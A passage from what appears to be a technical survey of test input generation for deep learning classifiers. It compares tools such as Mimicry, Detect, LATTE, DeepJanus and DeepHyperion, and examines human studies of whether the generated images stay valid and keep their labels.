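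Human raters saw the original class in 78.7% of HyNeA's images, 46.3% of GIFTbench's and 28.7% of Mimicry's. The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is too large to dismiss, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's loss terms and allowed it about 2,700 predictions per image instead of 15,000. The 20 raters saw 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry across two batches, and only four from GIFTbench.

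Like many adversarial attacks, HyNeA uses a loss that favours small pixel changes and a wrong label. The results aren't adversarial noise in the usual sense, because the diffusion model keeps the changes from looking like static and they are often visible. Still, an image that has hardly changed will keep its correct label. Part of HyNeA's advantage probably comes from staying close to the original image, where a test measures robustness more than generalisation.

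HyNeA can test systems that Mimicry can't. Mimicry has to sample an image of the target class, and the face generator in the experiment had no classes such as "wearing a hat", so Mimicry changed the intended attribute in 1% of cases. HyNeA changed it in all of them. HyNeA also made an object detector miss cars and other road users in street scenes, after about six predictions per image.

### Changing one feature at a time

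An image from Mimicry may differ from its seed in shape, texture and colour at once, so a tester who finds a failure can't tell which difference caused it. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) built a tool called Detect that changes a single feature, described in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Detect works further inside StyleGAN than Mimicry does, on 9,088 channels, many of which control one visible property, such as glasses or eyebrow height.

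Detect first estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's raw score for the expected answer and keeps the most influential channels in each layer. It then shifts these one at a time in the direction that lowers the score. If a shift lowers the score by more than 40%, a vision-language model receives the original image, the altered image and a map of the differences, and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Detect combines the model's classifications over several images by majority vote.

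Detect's next step depends on that verdict. For a classifier that detects glasses, the frames are relevant and the eyebrows are not. If a relevant feature changes, the correct label may change too, so Detect continues to the border and has the vision-language model relabel the result. If an irrelevant feature changes, the original label must still hold, so a large drop in the score indicates a shortcut, a cue that happened to occur with glasses in the training data. This is more careful than assuming that every image keeps its label, but it relies on the judgement of another neural network and on channels that are never perfectly separate.

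Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors with similar test accuracy: a fully trained ResNet50 (99.70%) and a vision transformer called SWAG (99.17%), of which only the final layers had been trained on faces. Of the 415 recurring changes that affected ResNet50, 329 concerned glasses, compared with 55 of 168 for SWAG. ResNet50's shortcuts included eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG's included face width and lighting. Test accuracy doesn't reveal these differences, and DeepJanus's original experiment didn't have to find them because it compared a good classifier with a poor one. A shortcut isn't necessarily a misbehaviour, however, since a detector whose score drops by half when the light changes may still give the right answer.

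To compare Detect with Mimicry, Chen and colleagues switched off the relevance check. On the glasses task, Detect took about 1.3 seconds per image and Mimicry took 97. Detect also altered the images less and came closer to the boundary. Mimicry came closer on car detection, perhaps because no single feature is enough to hide a car, and the difference on dog breeds was not significant. Detect's speed depends on access to the classifier's internals. Without it, the first stage alone took 140 seconds instead of 6 and picked channels with much less influence.

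Retraining the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of real and generated faces raised its accuracy on held-out generated images from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real faces stayed the same. The held-out images and their labels came from the same generator and labelling process as the training data, so the perfect score doesn't show that the detector would be more accurate on unusual faces in real photographs.

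### One step instead of a search

All these tools run the classifier repeatedly and use each result to guide the next attempt. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that generates images without this feedback loop. LATTE encodes a seed image and real images from other classes, which serve as anchors. For each anchor, it moves the seed's latent vector a set distance towards the anchor's, rounds the result to the nearest entries in the autoencoder's fixed, learned codebook, and decodes it. For example, a seed image of a 5 can be moved separately towards anchors among the 6s, 3s and 8s, producing one image per anchor.

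With 100 seeds and the same number of images per tool, LATTE found more failures than Mimicry or Sinvad on all six classifiers in the test:

| Classifier | Failures, LATTE | Mimicry | Sinvad | Seconds per 10,000 images, LATTE | Mimicry | Sinvad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 2,982 | 2,451 | 322 | 9 | 38 | 12 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 5,513 | 4,287 | 684 | 10 | 42 | 14 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 6,284 | 5,429 | 815 | 51 | 198 | 72 |

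Guidance may still be useful even if blind steps find more failures than a guided search. Mimicry tries to stop at a tie, where an image is about as likely to pass as to fail, so a count of failures understates its performance. LATTE's misbehaviour predicate is also broad. It counts any prediction that differs from the one for the original seed, and no person checked whether the images had kept their labels. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error. Some changes may come from encoding and decoding alone, as they did in the reconstruction test with Sinvad's autoencoders.

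Duan and colleagues used a separate vision network, rather than human ratings, to measure the distance between each generated image and its seed. LATTE's images were the closest to their seeds, with an average distance of 0.11 on MNIST, compared with 0.13 for Sinvad and 0.16 for Mimicry. A short distance makes it less likely that the image's correct label has changed, but doesn't rule it out.

Their second experiment partly avoids the difficulty. They gave each generated image to two classifiers trained for the same task and counted each disagreement as a failure. On MNIST, the classifiers disagreed on 2,756 of 10,000 images. If an image shows one clear digit, at least one classifier must be wrong, even if the digit is no longer the one LATTE started from. The tester still has to check whether the image shows a clear digit and, if it does, which classifier is wrong.

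## When a reported misbehaviour is not a fault

A reported misbehaviour can be false in two ways. The image may be invalid, like a 5 that has turned into a blot, or its correct label may have changed, like a 5 that has turned into a clear 6.

A tester can spot a blot without knowing what the image used to show. But a neat 6 looks like any other digit, so the tester will notice the mistake only by comparing the image with the label the generator expected.

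### Why the frontier attracts changed labels

Suppose a tester gradually turns a 5 into a 6. People read the image as a 5 up to stage 0.5 and as a 6 from stage 0.7, and disagree about the images in between. A tight frontier pair sits wherever the classifier switches from "5" to "6":

| Classifier switches at stage | What people see in both images | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A clear 5 | The failing image is a real fault |
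| 0.6 | Something between 5 and 6 | No clear fault |
| 0.8 | A clear 6 | The "passing" image is the real fault |

In the last row the classifier mislabels one image, but the report lists the other as the failure. The expected label is still "5", so the image that the classifier mistakes for a 5 counts as a pass and the one it correctly labels as a 6 counts as a failure.

Because people supply the training labels, training tends to move the point where the classifier's prediction changes towards the point where people would change their label. A better classifier therefore has a larger share of its frontier among inputs whose labels people dispute, at least for changes of shape that people notice.

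Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) give a similar account in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They call an image truly ambiguous if more than one label could be correct, regardless of how any particular classifier labels it. Images between the classifier's boundary and the ambiguous region are clear misclassifications. Adding them to the training data should improve the classifier, but adding images from inside the ambiguous region may not.

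### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella measured both kinds of false report in their 2022 study, presented at the ICSE conference in 2023. They compared two tools that change pixels (DeepXplore and DLFuzz), two that use generative models (Sinvad and Feature Perturbations) and DeepJanus. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from the digit 5 in each of MNIST and SVHN. All except DeepJanus, which had no input model for photographs, also produced 20 from ImageNet's "pizza" class.

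Two people looked at each image, 220 people in all, and either chose a class or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. The researchers dropped images that one person accepted and the other rejected. The validity figures are percentages of the remaining images, and the label figures are percentages of the valid ones:

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
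|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

DeepJanus does very well on MNIST, better than in 2020, when crowdworkers confirmed 76.7% of a sample that deliberately included its most distorted digits. It does badly on SVHN, where its vector model reduces a colour photograph of a house number to a black-and-white shape. People could still see some digit in 61% of these shapes, but it was seldom the original one.

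Sinvad's images of house numbers are more deceptive. People accepted 90% of them as valid house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A tester who checked only validity would have missed this change. The ImageNet figures deserve less weight, since Sinvad's 83% there is five images out of six.

### What remains of 100 reports

DeepJanus reported 100 misbehaviours on SVHN. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 76 images and judged 46 of those valid. Only 9% of the 46, about 4 images, kept their label. Even if all 24 disputed images were valid 5s, only about 28 of the 100 would be valid images that kept their label.

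The same calculation for every tool gives these approximate numbers:

| Generator | MNIST: agreed on | Valid | Label kept | SVHN: agreed on | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 93 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 99 | 98 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Sinvad | 96 | 96 | 56 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 94 | 93 | 50 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 96 | 89 | 76 | 46 | 4 |

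Across the five tools, about 72% of the misbehaviours reported on MNIST and about 23% of those on SVHN count as faults. Most of Sinvad's rejected reports are rejected because the generated input no longer has the seed's label, which a validity check alone would miss. DLFuzz has the highest share of reports that count as faults on MNIST, but largely because it barely alters the seed.

Each dataset contributed a single class. A 5 can easily become a 6 or a 3, and the figures could differ for a digit that resembles fewer others.

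### What automated validators measure

Having two people look at every image is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use a variational autoencoder, the kind of network Sinvad uses, trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is invalid.

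The validators set their thresholds differently:

- SelfOracle fits a bell-like curve with a long right tail, a gamma distribution, to the errors on the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the threshold follows from the curve. At the study's rate of 0.01%, SelfOracle should reject about one training image in 10,000.
- DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, from which DAIV computes how faithful the copy is. It then picks the threshold that best separates the two sets of images.

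On average the validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases. Accepting every image would have matched people's verdicts in 89% of cases because, according to the published counts, people accepted 96% of the MNIST images they agreed on, 81% of the SVHN images and 91% of the ImageNet images.

Validators are meant to reject bad images, and they did worse at this. People rejected 95 images. Thirty of these were house numbers from DeepJanus, but the validators rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including the 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 bad images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

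The validators fail on plain images because the training data varies so little. Every MNIST digit has a black background. If somebody brightens all 784 pixels by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder rebuilds the background as black, the squared error grows by about $784 \times 0.1^2 = 7.84$, roughly as much as if eight pixels had flipped from black to white. The digit is still easy to read. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted, and SelfOracle rejected 60.

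On varied photographs the opposite happens, because an autoencoder trained on ImageNet has learned so many edges, textures and colours that it can rebuild almost anything made from them. Both validators accepted all 80 ImageNet images, including some generated by Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. DAIV's outside images were celebrity faces, which share many of these features with ImageNet, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

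Neither validator checks the label. A 5 that has become a tidy 6 resembles thousands of training images, and the autoencoder copies it accurately.

### Better generators, same problem

Sharper generative models might remove much of the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* by running the same search algorithm with variational autoencoders, GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion as generators. The search lowers eval and stops at the first image for which eval is negative, so its images tend to lie just past the frontier. Two people again judged each image, and 364 people took part in total.

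Each generator had 100 seeds per task, but the search used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. The table shows how many of the failures reported at the larger of two mutation sizes were both valid and still of the expected class. Images on which the assessors disagreed about validity are excluded from this count.

| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
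| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, 363 of 1,104 reported failures survive, or about a third. The diffusion model is the best choice for photographs and the worst for digits, perhaps because it was trained on colour images before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to handwriting. It also takes almost a second for each MNIST image, while the autoencoder takes 0.27 milliseconds.

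Realism helps keep images valid more than it helps preserve their labels. People accepted 82 of the diffusion model's 87 teddy bear images as valid, but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. Of its 73 pizza images, 63 kept their label. For ImageNet, the researchers adapted a separate copy of the model to each of the two classes, which may have helped preserve the labels, though evidently not enough for teddy bears.

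Smaller mutations don't reliably prevent label changes either. On SVHN, 58% of the diffusion model's valid failures kept their label with small mutations and 18% with large ones. On CIFAR-10, 62% did with small mutations and 69% with large ones.

### Should the system have been unsure?

Ambiguous images may be worth keeping. If people can't decide whether a digit is a 5 or a 6, a classifier that is 99% confident of either has arguably misbehaved. In a medical system, an ambiguous scan should lead to a cautious estimate or a further examination, and testers need such scans to check whether it does.

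This argument requires images that are ambiguous to people, and a classifier's uncertainty is a poor way to find them. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and found 18 that seemed potentially ambiguous. Many of the others were ordinary digits that were hard for the classifier, and some were invalid.

They therefore built a generator, AmbiGuess, that doesn't use the classifier under test. It trains an autoencoder on just two classes, such as 3 and 8, and forces them into separate clusters in the latent space. Points between the clusters tend to produce images with features of both classes. The generator also estimates how strongly each image belongs to each class, but no panel of people checked these estimates. Some of the clothing images are also unrealistic as product photos, such as those that look like a shoe laid over a bag.

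Classifiers trained in the usual way were less certain about these ambiguous images, but their two most likely classes matched the intended pair for only 32% of the digits and 14% of the clothes. After training on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images, these figures rose to 95% and 87%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. Developers can therefore reasonably expect a classifier to recognise ambiguity, but they may have to train it to do so.

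Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 supervisors, which are programs that warn when a prediction may be unreliable. Two of them show the pattern. A score of 1 means that the supervisor always rates the problem image as more suspicious than an ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Supervisor | Ambiguous digits | Ambiguous clothes | Clothes given to a digit classifier | Digits given to a clothing classifier |
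|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Autoencoder's error | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The classifier's confidence is a better signal of ambiguity than the autoencoder, at least after training on the mixture. The autoencoder is excellent at detecting images of clothes among digits but useless at detecting digits among clothes. It has the same weakness when used as a validator on varied images.

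The argument for ambiguous images is sound, but it gives little support to most frontier searches. If the classifier is required to have low confidence on these images, the misbehaviour predicate has to change too. A classifier that gives "5" 46% and "6" 44% on an ambiguous image meets the new requirement, and Mimicry looks for exactly this kind of image. Failures would be ambiguous images on which the classifier is confident, and a search for ties moves away from those. DeepJanus can find some where the score changes steeply, but it still records them as wrong labels, so somebody has to recognise the ambiguity afterwards.

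### Models as judges

Newer validators learn from human judgements instead of relying on reconstruction error alone. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, which compares an altered image with its original using 13 measures. A small classifier combines these measures to judge whether the altered image is a valid test input. When the classifier isn't confident enough, a person decides, and the classifier is later retrained on that decision.

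Ghobari and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset and on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial fog, rain and snow. Average accuracy was 97%. Combining the measures gave a 15% improvement over reconstruction error alone, and asking people questions added a further 7.5%. In one rejected image, the snow was so thick that even an expert couldn't have seen a fault in the equipment.

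In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator on the human verdicts from the five-generator study. It agreed with people more often than six other validators, including ones based on multimodal language models, and its accuracy was up to 14% higher than that of the next best. But it was trained only to judge whether an image is valid, so it would probably still accept a 5 that has become a perfect 6.

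A vision-language model can check the label as well. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, tested systems that answer questions about pictures or decide whether a caption fits. Their tool alters the picture, the text or both, and a separate model, Llama-4-Maverick, judges each apparent failure in two steps:

1. The judge sees the original input, its correct answer and the altered input, but not the tested system's output. It decides whether the correct answer is preserved, has changed, or no longer exists because the input is invalid. It can also abstain.
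2. In a separate call, the judge sees the output and decides whether it is correct.

The tool reports a failure only if the old answer is still correct and the output is wrong. Hiding the output during the first step keeps it from influencing the judge's view of the correct answer.

The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In 14.8%, the alteration had changed the correct answer, even though filters had already removed most alterations that do so. In another 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4% the output was correct but worded differently. In a smaller experiment on three systems, removing the filters lowered the share of confirmed failures from 81.6% to 71.8%.

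Human annotators agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the sampled failures, depending on the task and the type of failure. If the judge confirms 82 of 100 apparent failures, people would accept roughly 75. The judge sometimes missed that the correct answer had changed, and sometimes contradicted itself by finding that the old answer still held and then marking that answer wrong.

Alterations also have to be checked together. In 8.3% of the apparent failures where both the picture and the text were altered, neither alteration alone changed the correct answer, but the two together did.

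These results make a model a plausible first filter when people can't check thousands of images by hand. But Duan and colleagues didn't steer their search towards the frontier, where the correct answer is most often disputed, so the judge's precision could well be lower there.

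## Other ways to guide the search: coverage, explanations and feature maps

A search that targets the frontier collects inputs whose labels people dispute. Other test generators have different goals, such as triggering unusual activity inside the network or finding failures on many different kinds of input, so a raw count of failures is a poor way to rank them against DeepJanus.

### Rewarding new neuron activity

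Programmers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. This is of little use for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from learned weights and which runs nearly the same statements on every input. DeepXplore counts neurons instead. For a set of tests $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

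where $\mathrm{out}(n, x)$ is the neuron's output on input $x$, rescaled within its layer to lie between 0 and 1.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. On one input, four neurons have an output above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. If a second input pushes another neuron above 0.75, coverage at that threshold rises to 33%.

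Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer for image classifiers works roughly like this:

1. It puts correctly classified images in a queue of seeds.
2. It picks a seed and alters it, for example by adding fog, motion blur or extra brightness.
3. It runs the network on the result and reports a failure if the label is wrong.
4. If the altered image raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the queue and can alter it further.

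The fuzzer does not reward progress towards the frontier. A digit whose eval has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 is close to failing, but the fuzzer discards it unless it activates new neurons.

The method assumes that higher coverage makes a better set of tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this on six classifiers and two steering networks. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards evenly spread activity within each layer, which increases coverage. With various settings they made 2,095 sets of tests, more than 200,000 images in all, and correlated coverage with three qualities of a test set:

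| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that cause an error | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm fault detection. The first row supports a weaker claim, because 33 of the 64 correlations were negative, about as many as we would expect by chance if coverage had nothing to do with finding faults. The evidence that raising coverage makes images less realistic is stronger. All the faults were adversarial, so coverage could still help to find functional failures, such as misread digits in unfamiliar handwriting. But neuron coverage seldom pointed towards faults, which a guide for the search needs to do.

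More recent fuzzers can use other kinds of coverage. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage criteria and three ways of picking seeds on four image datasets, 84 combinations in all. Some criteria track individual neurons. For instance, k-multisection coverage splits each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Others use only the network's late-layer summary of an image and measure how unusual it is compared with those of the training images.

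The choice of criterion changed the running time far more than the results. Fuzzing with latent space class dispersion, which mainly needs the centre of each class, took 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took 8.7 times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days. No criterion was consistently best. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered it on the original test images by only 0.4 points. The gain is so large partly because the retraining images and the new test images were made with the same kinds of fog, blur and brightness changes. If such different criteria give similar results, the image changes may account for most of those results. Comparing these runs with fuzzing that ignores coverage would settle this.

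Seed selection made a clearer difference. With the strategy from the fuzzer TensorFuzz, 7% of the seeds led to a failure, compared with 65% for the strategy from another fuzzer, DeepHunter. A new strategy from Vekariya and colleagues, which distributes mutations more evenly, reached 78%. DeepJanus's repopulation also aims to waste fewer seeds.

### Filling a map of features

A developer can't tell from a list of activated neurons which digits the classifier misreads. DeepHyperion instead searches over properties that people can see. It outputs a feature map, a grid whose axes are measurable features and whose cells each hold one input.

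The tester has to choose the features first. For digits, three of DeepHyperion's developers described 30 MNIST images, discussed their disagreements and settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (how broken up the strokes are) and rotation. They then rated 600 more images and looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of bright pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with boldness, and the total distance between consecutive sections of the digit had a correlation of 0.90 with discontinuity. They dropped smoothness because its best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 and they had often disagreed when rating it.

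For roads, the features include the number of turns and the radius of the tightest bend. Two driving features measure the car's average distance from the lane centre and how much its steering angle varies.

DeepHyperion then fills the map with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. An input with value $f_i$ for feature $i$ goes into the cell with index

$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i f_i \rfloor$$

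where the constant $\alpha_i$ sets the width of the cells and the brackets mean rounding down. The search works as follows:

1. It places a varied set of seeds on the map.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and mutates a copy of the input there, using the same input models as DeepJanus.
3. It runs the system on the mutant and computes its features and eval.
4. If the mutant's cell is empty, the mutant goes in. If not, the input with the lower eval keeps the cell.
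5. It returns to step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose boldness is the number of bright pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for both boldness and discontinuity, so each cell is 10 units wide. The search starts with seeds A and B and makes four mutants. With invented numbers:

| Digit | Made from | Bright pixels | Discontinuity | Cell | eval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 104 | 4 | (10, 0) | 0.90 | Stored |
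| B | – | 95 | 12 | (9, 1) | 0.60 | Stored |
| C | A | 97 | 6 | (9, 0) | 0.70 | Stored in an empty cell |
| D | C | 93 | 11 | (9, 1) | 0.20 | Replaces B |
| E | D | 88 | 13 | (8, 1) | −0.15 | Stored in an empty cell |
| F | A | 106 | 3 | (10, 0) | 0.95 | Discarded, since A has a lower eval |

The map now looks like this:

| Bright pixels | Discontinuity 0–9 | Discontinuity 10–19 |
|---|---|---|
| 100–109 | A, 0.90 | empty |
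| 90–99 | C, 0.70 | D, 0.20 |
| 80–89 | empty | E, −0.15 |

A developer can quickly see that the problem is with thin, broken digits. C got a place even though it is far from failing, and it led to D and then E. A search that always mutated the digit with the lowest eval would have started from B and never made C.

D passes and E fails. Because E is a mutant of D, the two may be similar enough to form a frontier pair, but the map doesn't record this. If a failing digit later replaces D in its cell, the map loses the passing member of the pair.

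For each cell, DeepHyperion also calculates the share of all generated digits, including discarded ones, that failed. It highlights a cell if this share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. At the usual 95% confidence level, seven failures out of seven digits aren't quite enough (the lower end is 64.6%), but eight out of eight are.

On the digit maps, thin 5s that lean to the left were very likely to fail. Bold 5s were also hard when part of the stroke closed into a circle, but *DeepHyperion* notes that these can pass for a 6 or a 9, so in some cases the correct label has probably changed and the model is not at fault. For driving, clear danger zones appeared only on maps that included a measure of the driving, such as distance from the lane centre. These zones describe the failures more than they explain them, because a car that keeps straying from the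 centre is obviously more likely to leave its lane.

### DeepHyperion against DeepJanus

In the same time, DeepHyperion reported far more failures than DLFuzz and DeepJanus. The table gives averages per run, which for DeepHyperion vary with the features on the map:

| Tool | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | – |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |

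DeepHyperion's failure totals include near-copies, so counting the map cells with at least one failure is fairer. On the driving map where DeepHyperion did best, its failures occupied 53 cells on average and DeepJanus's occupied about 5. But DeepJanus returned only about five failing roads per run, so its failures could hardly have occupied more cells.

Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, therefore also counted the failures that DeepJanus generated but left out of its final output. On digits, DeepHyperion's failures still occupied significantly more cells, as one would expect, because of the two tools only DeepHyperion rewards reaching new cells.

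The same study introduced DeepHyperion-CS, which uses a contribution score to help choose which inputs to mutate. An input's score is the number of its mutants that were placed on the map divided by the number of times the search has picked it. An input with three successful mutants from four picks scores 0.75, and a fifth pick without success lowers this to 0.6. Inputs not yet picked score 1. In the experiments, the search favoured high-scoring inputs about half the time and otherwise picked at random.

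DeepHyperion-CS makes two smaller changes that affect which failures survive. It ignores how far eval falls below −0.1, so a badly misread digit can't displace a slightly misread one. It also keeps every digit within a pixel distance of 2 from its seed. This limit, which DeepJanus lacks, should help preserve labels.

DeepHyperion-CS was compared with DeepHyperion on six feature combinations, three for digits and three for driving. It exposed significantly more misbehaviours on five of them and was up to 65% more efficient. For driving, however, Zohdinasab and colleagues made at least ten runs and stopped when the difference became significant or they reached 20. Checking repeatedly makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance, so the driving results are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The digit results don't have this problem because the number of runs was fixed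 at 30.

### Features without experts

Choosing features by hand takes expert work, and the DeepHyperion team could not define measurable ones for ImageNet photographs. In 2026, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella presented DeepTheia in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. DeepTheia gets its features from a neural network, which can be the system under test or a separate image network such as VGGNet.

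DeepTheia feeds an image to the network and takes the list of numbers a late layer outputs. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these lists vary most across the dataset. Those directions become the axes of the map, and MAP-Elites fills it as before. DeepTheia can also alter images with a diffusion model, so it doesn't need an input model either.

The experiments cover handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, but not text or driving. On digits, DeepTheia's features separated failures from passes better than the hand-made features did. Independent assessors found its groups of failing images understandable in over 78% of cases. But the axes have no names, so a developer has to look at the images in a cell and work out what they share.

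Retraining on DeepTheia's images raised the classifier's accuracy on some combinations of features from 0% to as much as 99.96%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This is an improvement only if the labels are right, and DeepTheia assumes that a slightly altered image keeps its label. That assumption often failed when Maryam and colleagues searched with diffusion models. If an altered 5 has become a 6, retraining trains the classifier to call it a 5, and testing on similar images counts that wrong answer as correct.

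### Using explanations to choose the change

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion both mutate control points at random, and many of these mutations barely affect the score. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations to choose better mutations. An explanation here is an estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to the network's prediction, such as a heat map over the pixels of an image or a weight for each word in a film review.

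XMutant turns the heat map into a weight for each control point and picks a point at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The heat map also determines which way the point moves. XMutant then redraws the input, runs the system and repeats these steps until the system fails or the budget runs out. It has no fitness function because Chen and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the explanations alone.

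They compared XMutant with DeepJanus on three tasks. These are the largest gains for each:

| Task | Extra failures | Speed in finding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208% | 3 times as fast |
| Handwritten digits | 125% | 7 times as fast |
| Driving | 27% | 2 times as fast |

The increase in failures found is smallest for driving, where each run takes the most computing time. A heat map explains the steering for a single camera image, but moving a control point changes several seconds of driving, so the explanation may guide the search less precisely.

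Human assessors judged about 90% of XMutant's failing inputs valid and found that about 70% kept their label. If the second figure is a share of the valid inputs, roughly 63 of 100 reported failures are real faults. Most of the explanation methods that Chen and colleagues used need access to the network's internals. The exception, LIME, needs many extra runs of the network for each explanation.

The comparison counts only failures, so it ignores the similar passing inputs that DeepJanus also finds. XMutant saves only the failing input, but it could also save a similar passing one with little extra work. Its seeds all pass and it stops at the first failure, so the version just before the failing one must have passed, and the two differ by a single mutation.

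### Does a Pareto search cover the failures?

DeepJanus and many other test generators use NSGA-II, which looks for the best trade-offs between objectives, but a tester usually wants to find every kind of failure. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that searching for the best trade-offs is badly suited to this goal.

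One of the systems they tested parks a car automatically and must avoid a pedestrian. Each test sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. The search has two objectives, to minimise the distance between the car and the pedestrian and to maximise the car's speed when they are closest. A test fails if both measurements cross a threshold.

The failing tests fill an area on a chart of the two objectives, while the Pareto front is at most a curve along the edge of that area. Suppose a test fails when the car comes within 1 m at more than 1 m/s. A test that ends at 0.2 m and 2 m/s dominates one that ends at 0.5 m and 1.5 m/s, so the search ranks the first higher, although the second also fails and may have a different cause.

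This argument can't settle the matter alone. Random testing also returns a finite number of points, which don't fill an area either, so what counts is how the points are spread. To measure this, Sorokin and colleagues defined an indicator called Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). Let $Z$ be a reference set of failures spread over the whole failing region, and $A$ the failures that a search found. In the version they used, CID is the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest one found:

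$$\mathrm{CID}(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \min_{x \in A} \lVert z - x \rVert$$

A lower CID is better. Suppose the reference failures lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 on a line. A search that finds failures at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 has distances of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.7, so its CID is 0.325. A search that finds only 0.15 and 0.85 has a CID of 0.05.

For the parking system, the reference set came from a grid of 15,625 simulations, with 25 values for each of the three inputs. The researchers used three definitions of failure and gave each search 2,000 simulations, repeated ten times. They included a version of NSGA-II with a novelty reward and repopulation modelled on DeepJanus, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the search space:

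| | Loose definition | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the grid that fails | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| CID, random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| CID, NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| CID, NSGA-II with novelty and repopulation | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| CID, OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |

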